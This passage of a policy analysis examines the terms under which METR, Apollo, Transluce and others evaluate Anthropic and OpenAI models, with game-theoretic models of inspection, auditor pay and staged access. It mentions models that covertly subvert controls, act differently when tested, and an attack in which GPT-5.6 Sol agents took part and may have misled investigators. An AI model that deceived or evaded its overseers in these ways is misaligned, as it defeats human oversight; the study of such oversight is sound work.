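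The six METR researchers have third-tier access, which excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the models' internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when a question requires it. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the risks of models not doing what people intend). In return, the six are bound by agreements and keep their work from other METR researchers, even those collaborating with Anthropic on something else.

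Anthropic set narrow categories for redaction in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far without revealing the redacted content. But even limited redactions can matter. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions in a separate METR assessment, published in November, restricted how precisely METR could describe the speed-up in Anthropic's development.

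SecureBio is in the first tier. After a pilot review of an earlier risk report, it is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic is both its client and its business partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it called pooled or government funding a better arrangement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies also have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic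 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on any single AI company, but it has a business reason to want Anthropic to do well. METR doesn't, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison isn't perfect. The most obvious difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

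### OpenAI's first phase

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each organisation has a separate assignment, and the terms of the agreements differ considerably.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions:

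- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them
- whether tests can provoke them to do so
- whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo will see relevant code and training data, and the reasoning and rewards recorded in training runs. It can also query checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

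OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo can publish what it learns in discussions with approved OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

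The case for attestation is reasonable, since an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a company can't easily disown a statement it has confirmed. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard when it asks for confirmation, and OpenAI can often guess who said it because it approved the list of interviewees. So an employee with something embarrassing to report might prefer not to be interviewed.

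Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a shorter pilot with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks, from early December, checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts of earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace but doesn't pay Transluce.

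Transluce controls its own report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction seems more serious, because nobody outside OpenAI can test those models independently.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction or a refusal of access, it raises the matter first with its contact at OpenAI and then with executives and the committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. Transluce can therefore appeal to people other than the managers it is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governing structure.

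METR's arrangement is less settled. OpenAI said it intends to have METR carry out two assessments. In the first, METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR would set its own priorities, but only within that run and within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". The second assessment, which the two sides had agreed to only preliminarily, would be another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes, in a footnote to its announcement, that the first assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR wrote then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

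Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but its assignment is still mainly to help OpenAI.

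The table compares the main terms at the two companies as they stood in late November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | METR: roughly what internal risk teams see | Selected models, training runs and records, different for each assessor |
| Main exclusions | METR: customer data, legally privileged material, usually model architecture | Apollo: anything outside the agreed scope, and some material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
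| Talking to staff | METR: staff encouraged to share as with a colleague | Apollo: interviewees approved by OpenAI, and attestation or independent evidence needed to publish |
| Approval to publish | Required in the first tier only | Not required of Transluce, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | METR: narrow categories fixed in advance | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
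| If they disagree | METR can object in public | Transluce can appeal to a board committee and report the effect on its conclusions |
| Next step | SecureBio: Anthropic will consider wider rights after the current review | Transluce: a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The dispute is over whether the pilots break Altman's promise or are a first step towards keeping it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their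 work. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, which is harder if the company picks the employees.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company has the final say over much of what assessors investigate or can set different terms for each assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can use a process to get company statements about things assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims.

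The lack of standards is a weak excuse for the gap, because Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR far more access a month earlier. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators much less access than METR. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while Transluce doesn't need OpenAI's. If in 2027 OpenAI gives one of its four assessors something like the access METR has at Anthropic, the pilots will look like a cautious start, which will be much harder to believe if the second round has the same limits.

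### The dismissals

The rules on talking to staff are especially sensitive at OpenAI because it dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang while it was still negotiating with assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

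Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to such organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. KJZZ reported that, in an open letter, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

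OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Its research leaders said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, would continue to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

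The approved list in Apollo's agreement limits whom Apollo can hear from, but it also gives the people on it clear permission to talk. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders might value that permission more than a general assurance that OpenAI welcomes debate. The person Apollo most needs to meet may well be someone who isn't on the list and so lacks that protection.

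### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators set out what they wanted before most of these terms existed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026, lists five conditions. More than 100 people had signed it when the Forum published it, and The Indian Express reported more than 200 signatories in October.

The first condition is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR and Transluce meet the payment requirement, since neither takes payment for the work. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic and Anthropic's approval of first-tier reports both conflict with independence.

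Under the second condition, a company should embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to report where they disagree. Both companies have more than one evaluator, but OpenAI gave its four evaluators separate assignments, so they may have few chances to disagree about the same evidence.

The third condition requires transparency about methods, findings, access and terms, and unfiltered communication with the company's board. The signatories accept redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Transluce's direct line to the board committee fits this condition well, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models does not, and "other non-public information" is a much broader ground for redaction than the letter allows. METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to the condition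 because the categories of redactable information are narrow and fixed in advance.

The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The terms Transluce has published include no such protection, though Transluce has less reason to worry about losing funding because OpenAI doesn't pay it. The letter has no matching protection for staff, even though an employee who speaks to an evaluator is at least as exposed to retaliation, as the dispute over the dismissals makes clear.

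The fifth condition is access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. METR's access at Anthropic comes close, with the partial exception of model architecture, but none of OpenAI's four assessors has comparable access.

The letter isn't binding, and some evaluators have accepted weaker terms. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity in September, and in November his organisation agreed to a pilot that doesn't meet several of the letter's conditions. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since an evaluator that holds out for all five conditions may get no access at all, and Transluce has been open about the limits it accepted. It will document them using AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, which METR and SecureBio also adopted early. But a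 report can follow the standard closely even when the evaluation it describes was severely limited.

### What decides the next stage

The clearest link between past conduct and further access is in SecureBio's arrangement with Anthropic, which will consider giving SecureBio more access once it finishes a task. Anthropic has promised only to consider this, so SecureBio could do excellent work and stay in the first tier. Anthropic similarly approves new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other, and gives established evaluators more freedom.

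OpenAI also largely decides its own next steps. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't finalised the details. This is better than having no stated plan, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving access to any particular model or record. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

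Publicity limits this discretion. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain the limits of its work, and METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions. A company can still refuse a request, but it can't easily keep the refusal secret. A list of refused requests could be more useful than the original announcement to a regulator trying to judge a developer's sincerity, provided the regulator also knows what the evaluator asked for and why.

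These steps mostly depend on whether the company is satisfied with the evaluator. An evaluator that finds something alarming may need deeper access to understand it, just when the company has the most reason to be dissatisfied with it. The Hugging Face investigation is an encouraging exception, since OpenAI allowed more visits and supplied more transcripts after METR and Redwood pointed out the gaps. But OpenAI agreed to that case by case, when the attack was already public, and it might be less accommodating about a problem nobody outside the company knew about.

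## What inspectors can detect, and how their capacity affects behaviour

Even generous access does little good if inspectors can't find the problems that exist. Their ability to find them depends on their skill, numbers and time, and on whether they have access only to a model's answers or also to the model itself, its training data, and the company's records and staff.

### What each kind of access can establish

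An inspector who can only put questions to a model and read the answers can still prove that it is capable of something, because one success is enough. Proving that it never misbehaves is much harder. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. An inspector who samples n conversations sees at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

If a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 conversations, an inspector who samples 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the inspector has only learned about conversations like the ones in the sample. Real users may ask for different things, and some models behave differently when they are being tested.

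*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors need to examine a model's internals and see how the company built it. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues observed that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products anyone could use.

An inspector who has a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) can retrain it to bring out abilities that its ordinary answers don't show. Training data helps explain why a model misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident, try to reproduce what it did, and search the training data for similar behaviour. In a more thorough inquiry, they would also remove parts of the data to see whether the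 behaviour changed. These tests could show whether a developer's planned fix addresses the cause.

Even with the model and its data, an inspector can't tell what the company did with them. The inspector also needs access to records and staff to learn which safeguards were on, who knew about a problem and what they decided. The developer produces most of this evidence and often selects what the inspector sees, which makes it less reliable. Interviews help because an engineer can explain how someone put a dataset together and what it leaves out.

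### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

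AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots to make them so. Since only AAL-4 would rule out serious deception, a sufficiently determined cosmetic developer could pass any audit possible today.

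A conclusion can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### The inspection game

Inspectors can be useful even when they find nothing, because a developer that expects them to catch a violation may decide not to commit it. Suppose that breaking a safety commitment, for example by skipping promised tests to release a model sooner, is worth b = 2 to a developer. An inspector examines any given release with probability r, and if it does, it detects a violation with probability d. Detection costs the developer F = 10. Breaking the commitment is then worth b − r × d × F on average, and keeping it is worth 0. The developer keeps it if

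r × d × F ≥ b, which here means r ≥ 0.2 / d.

An inspector who never misses a violation needs to examine only one release in five, while one with a 0.25 chance of detecting a violation needs to examine four in five. If the chance is below 0.2, examining every release isn't enough, and only deeper access, better inspectors or a larger penalty would help. At a detection chance of 0.1, the penalty would have to be at least 20.

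When the inspector is an evaluator, F consists of the bad publicity, lost customers and any regulatory action that follow its report. If nobody reacts to the report, F is 0 and the evaluator's skill does not affect the developer's behaviour.

The inspection rate also has to apply wherever the developer might break the rules. If a contract limits inspectors to certain training runs, the rate may be 1 for those runs, but it is 0 for all the others, so a cosmetic developer can move the violation to one of them.

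Deterrence does nothing about faults the developer hasn't noticed. A sincere developer still wants a high d, because it can't repair those faults until someone finds them.

So far the inspector has kept to a fixed rate. If it decides afresh each time, and inspections take effort, no predictable pattern lasts. An inspector facing a developer that always complied would stop looking, the developer would start breaking its commitments, and the inspector would have to start looking again. In equilibrium both sides are unpredictable. Let an inspection cost the inspector k = 1 and let catching a violation be worth v = 10 to it. The inspector is indifferent about looking when the developer's chance of violating, q, satisfies

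q × d × v = k, so q = 0.1 / d.

The developer breaks its commitments 10% of the time when inspections always detect violations, and 40% of the time when they have a 25% chance of detecting them. The penalty F doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger penalty lets the inspector inspect less often but doesn't reduce violations. Better detection does reduce them. A credible commitment to a fixed inspection rate, such as a legal duty to examine a certain share of releases, also reduces violations because the inspector can't inspect less once the developer starts to comply.

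### When the developer doesn't know how good the inspector is

A developer usually has to guess d, and that guess determines whether it is deterred. Suppose it thinks an inspector is equally likely to be strong, with a detection chance of 0.8, or weak, with a chance of 0.1, for an average of 0.45. If the inspector examines half of all releases, the developer's expected loss from a violation is 0.5 × 0.45 × 10 = 2.25, which is more than the 2 it would gain. The developer therefore complies even if the inspector is weak and would not deter a developer that knew this.

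A shallow first stage can destroy this useful uncertainty. Say the developer already knows of a fault in its model and watches whether the inspector finds it. A strong inspector finds it 60% of the time at this stage and a weak one 10% of the time. If the inspector misses it, the developer's belief that the inspector is strong falls from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The average chance of detection falls to about 0.32 and the expected penalty for a violation to about 1.6, so breaking its commitments becomes worthwhile for the developer. This happens to a strong inspector 40% of the time through bad luck. The first stage of access can therefore reveal the inspector's weakness as well as the developer's.

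A missed fault does less damage if access was so limited that no inspector could have done well. If even a strong inspector would find the fault only 15% of the time, a miss lowers the developer's belief that the inspector is strong only to about 0.49, and the developer still complies. An evaluator given four days for a job that normally takes 20 has good reason to say so publicly, because otherwise the developer and others may blame a poor result on the evaluator.

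A strong inspector gains by showing its strength if the developer underestimates it and hasn't yet decided whether to break a rule. When CAISI turned two apparently useless security holes in ChatGPT Agent into a working attack in 2025, it gave OpenAI a reason to expect more from CAISI next time. A weak inspector gains by staying quiet about its ability, but only while some strong ones do too. If proving strength were easy and safe, every strong inspector would do it, and developers would assume that any inspector who stayed quiet was weak.

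Strong inspectors have reasons not to demonstrate what they can detect, since a demonstration may reveal the method and make it easier to evade. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, mentions the related concern that sensitive test results could end up in the data used to train models. An inspector can avoid some of these risks by publishing how often it finds deliberately planted faults, without explaining how it finds them.

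A reputation for thorough detection can also keep an inspector out. If access is voluntary, a cosmetic developer will refuse anyone it expects to uncover everything, and a sincere one may also refuse if it fears a crackdown. So an evaluator may do better with a modest reputation until it has access. A regulator that can compel access doesn't have this problem.

### How much capacity inspectors have

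METR had around 35 employees when Business Insider reported on its hiring, according to Business Standard. The six who now work inside Anthropic would be about a sixth of that number. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent rather than money. Its job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year.

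METR takes no money from AI companies, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But by its own account it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. This matters because a company that supplies part of an evaluator's capacity could also withdraw it.

The US government's centre, CAISI, has much less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would double this, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year.

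ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

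The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than the US centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts AISI's funding at almost six times the US centre's and its staff at more than three times, while ABC News puts its funding at about eight times. The two funding ratios imply a British budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million a year.

The difference in funding may already affect what the two bodies find. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. I wouldn't attribute this gap entirely to money, because Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington and says the administration has sidelined them.

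### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what a small team can do in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the conditions of the inquiry in unusual detail. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the company's planned fixes would help.

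The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them extremely long. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. For a full inquiry, METR wants transcripts, interviews, the main model and the training data, and the team had only the first two. The team had six days, while METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

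OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The fuller set the team received on its last visit came from a broader search. To check how complete this set was, the team drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that it had just over 90% of the relevant activity. Other inspectors could copy this check, though it depends on the developer supplying a complete list of messages.

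Three people couldn't read all of this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expect others remain. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt called the agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about it.

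Wijk and colleagues say the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. That seems right, but it means the evaluators' ability to detect problems at OpenAI depended partly on an OpenAI model they had reason to distrust.

### What auditors are paid for

Giving auditors more money improves detection only if they have a reason to spend it on detection. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) models a government that wants good auditors but can't tell good ones from bad. Each of 50 auditors chooses whether to invest in high-quality methods, which leave it with a loss of 1, or to do poor work and break even. High-quality auditors catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main illustration, and low-quality ones never do. Each of 50 AI companies sees which kind of auditor it faces, then chooses whether to develop AI safely or cut corners to win a race. An auditor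 that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

In the model, auditors and companies tend to imitate whichever of their peers are doing better, and occasionally try something new, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. Bova calculates how much time the whole population spends in each pattern of behaviour in the long run, and compares two ways for the government to pay auditors.

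Under what Bova calls adversarial incentives, the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. This fails because companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, so the good auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and is left with a loss of 1 from its investment. A bad auditor also catches nobody but has invested nothing. Auditors therefore learn to stop investing, and companies keep cutting corners.

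Under "vigilant" incentives, the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it discovers the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies behave earns 0.2 after subtracting the cost of good auditing, which is 1. A bad auditor's companies cut corners, so it loses the payment and earns 0. Any payment above 1 therefore makes good auditing worthwhile. Some auditors still become complacent over time, and unsafe behaviour returns for a while.

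The bounty fails because companies can see how capable the auditor is. If they could not, the auditor could catch some of them by surprise. An auditor working for bounties therefore has a reason to hide its ability, even though showing it would prevent more harm. Reputation can work like a bounty. Bova warns against rating auditors by how much wrongdoing they uncover, and the same warning could apply to donors who are most impressed by alarming reports.

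Bova also compares private auditors on vigilant incentives with a government regulator that is just as good at detection. The regulator reduces risk more, but it slows companies down even when the risks are too low to justify it. Private auditors avoid much of this because they stop investing when they can't change what companies do. This advantage shrinks if AI can seriously harm outsiders, because slowing companies down unnecessarily then matters relatively little.

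These results come from a model, not from observations of auditors, and two of its assumptions fit frontier AI badly. The model assumes that a government can force every company to hire an auditor, and the benefits weaken when the market has around 10 companies instead of 50. The vigilant scheme also needs a government that can discover what auditors missed, which would be difficult for a US centre with $10 million a year.

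### Public and private auditing in nine industries

Other industries have combined public and private auditing in many ways. Stein and colleagues compared nine cases, most of them American, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software, radio devices and companies' annual reports. They ranked each by how uncertain and serious its risks are, how costly it is to verify claims, how sensitive the information is, and how concentrated the market is.

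Government bodies were most involved where these factors were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and annual reports, where there is far more to check and a single failure usually does less harm. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in AI tests that need grey- or white-box access and concern critical risks. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most governance and security checks, along with standard black-box tests.

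This division would need many more people than governments now have. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. Their estimate, which they call rough, assumes that the US industry is worth $25 billion, as it was in 2024. They expect the need for staff to grow with the industry.

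The nine cases show how countries divide the work, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether the division is effective. They assumed that good arrangements are ones that suit their industry. An industry could have private auditors because they work well there, or because it lobbied for them.

### Whether small teams give false assurance

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, on METR's work at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks, he says, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, and he expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. He worries that outsiders will mistake a few spot checks for a full audit, though he would still rather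 have the six than not.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that a small group with deep access can learn something important that it didn't already believe. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before late 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably explained most of the change. Its team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted some of the key findings.

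The inspection game also provides some support for using small teams, since reliable inspectors can deter violations by examining only one release in five. This works only if the inspectors choose which release to examine and the developer can't predict their choice.

A clean report from a small team deserves much less weight than a report of a problem. If six people examine a random tenth of a company's training runs, they will miss a serious fault confined to one run at least nine times out of ten, however good they are.

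## Why access starts small, and when small steps build trust

Economists have a well-developed argument for starting small when two parties could gain from working together but at least one of them may be planning to cheat. The drawback is that an inspector with six people or six days sees only a small part of a company, so asking for full access at once can be tempting.

### Why the untrustworthy leave early

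Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship and separately decide, over time, whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows whether the other can be trusted in the long run. His summary of the research project uses arms treaties as an example. Countries usually agree in phases because a country that carried out a huge agreement at once would face disaster if the other side cheated. Watson adds that low stakes can also lead a party that was always going to cheat to do so early, while the damage is small.

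He extended the model in 2002. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes the two papers as showing that trustworthy partners can always reach lasting cooperation by starting small, however little each trusted the other at first.

Hua and Watson define trustworthiness by comparing the gain from betrayal with the value of cooperating forever. Suppose cooperation at full stakes yields 1 in every period, and each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by 0.9. Cooperating forever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Someone who would gain 8 from a betrayal, which ends the relationship, does better by cooperating, while someone who would gain 12 will betray sooner or later. Lower stakes shrink the value of cooperation and the gain from betrayal in the same proportion, so they reduce the victim's loss without making anyone more trustworthy.

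The untrustworthy partner still has to choose when to betray. If it waits one period, it collects another payoff from cooperating and then betrays at whatever the stakes are by then. Write x for its gain from betrayal at full stakes and g for the factor by which the stakes grow each period. It betrays now if

x ≥ 1 + 0.9 × g × x.

With x = 12, this holds only if the stakes grow by less than about 1.9% per period. With x = 20, they can grow by up to about 5.6%. So the most tempted partners drop out even when the stakes rise fairly quickly, but those who are only slightly untrustworthy drop out only if the stakes barely rise. A faster schedule gets honest partners to full cooperation sooner, but also gives dishonest ones a reason to keep behaving well until there is more to take.

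A slow schedule is also hard to stick to. Once some untrustworthy partners have dropped out, the other side trusts those who remain a little more and would like to speed up. If everyone can foresee this, the remaining cheats wait for the stakes to rise. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the party setting the stakes would never want to rewrite partway through. Under that condition, the stakes still start small and rise gradually to their maximum.

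Watson found that when both sides doubt each other, the stakes rise faster and untrustworthy parties reveal themselves sooner than when only one side has doubts. A likely reason is that a cheat who waits risks being cheated first. This finding is mildly encouraging for staged access, where both sides have doubts.

Starting small is useful for more than catching cheats. Hua and Watson describe a 2003 model by Rauch and Watson in which two firms hide nothing from each other but don't know whether they will work well together. A small first order is sometimes the best way to find out. They also describe a model by Ghosh and Ray (1996) in which people can leave one partner for another who knows nothing of their past. If every new relationship starts at a low level, people lose something by leaving, which discourages cheating. Similarly, an evaluator that abused its access at one developer would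 have to start again with shallow access at another, if another developer let it in at all.

### A two-stage version of the opening game

In the one-stage game, a developer gained 4 from opening to a restrained regulator, lost 6 in a crackdown, and opened only if it put the chance of restraint above 0.6. Suppose it can now open in two stages. The first stage exposes a share s = 0.25 of what full access would, so the developer gains 1 if there is no crackdown and loses 1.5 if there is. The second stage is full access, with the original gain of 4 or loss of 6. A crackdown in the first stage ends the arrangement. For simplicity, we assume that a restrained regulator already believes the developer is sincere.

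If punitive regulators always struck at the first opportunity, a quiet first stage would prove that the regulator was restrained. The developer would collect 1 + 4 = 5 from a restrained regulator and lose only 1.5 to a punitive one. It would open if

5p − 1.5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1.5 / 6.5 ≈ 0.23.

Splitting access into two stages would then cut the trust required by more than half.

But a punitive regulator can wait. Suppose a strike is worth 1 to it at full access and s = 0.25 in the first stage, and let δ be the value it puts today on a gain of 1 in the next stage. If it is sure the developer will grant full access next, it waits whenever δ is above s. Only a very impatient regulator, such as an official about to leave office, would strike in the first stage. If the punitive regulator waits, both kinds of regulator behave perfectly in the first stage, so the developer learns nothing from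 it.

Suppose the developer starts with a belief of 0.4 and δ is 0.9. If all punitive regulators waited, the developer's belief would still be 0.4 after the first stage, and full access would be worth 4 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.6 = −2. The developer would stop there. But a punitive regulator that expected the developer to stop would have nothing to wait for, so it would strike in the first stage. A quiet first stage would then be good evidence of restraint, and the developer should continue after all. Neither pattern is stable, and the equilibrium lies between them, with each side's behaviour partly unpredictable:

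1. Punitive regulators wait just often enough that a quiet first stage raises the developer's belief to 0.6, where it is indifferent about going on. If w is their chance of waiting, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6w) = 0.6, which gives w ≈ 0.44.
2. The developer goes on just often enough that a punitive regulator is indifferent between striking and waiting. If q is its chance of going on, 0.25 = 0.9q, which gives q ≈ 0.28.
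3. The first stage stays quiet with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.44 ≈ 0.67. It is worth 0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 1.5 ≈ +0.17 to the developer.
4. The second stage adds nothing on average, because at a belief of 0.6 its gains and losses cancel out.

So a developer that would have lost 2 on average by opening fully can gain 0.17 by opening in stages. This success is modest, since a restrained regulator gets full access only 28% of the time despite having done nothing wrong. A crackdown happens 33% of the time in the first stage and about 7% of the time in the second.

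Shrinking the first stage further doesn't help much. The developer benefits from the first stage only if it is more than 60% likely to stay quiet, and in this equilibrium that requires a starting belief above 0.36, whatever the size of s. A smaller stage also makes the developer less willing to continue, because a stage is informative only if it offers something worth exploiting. At s = 0.05, a punitive regulator gives up so little by waiting that the developer can continue only about 6% of the time.

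### What to put first

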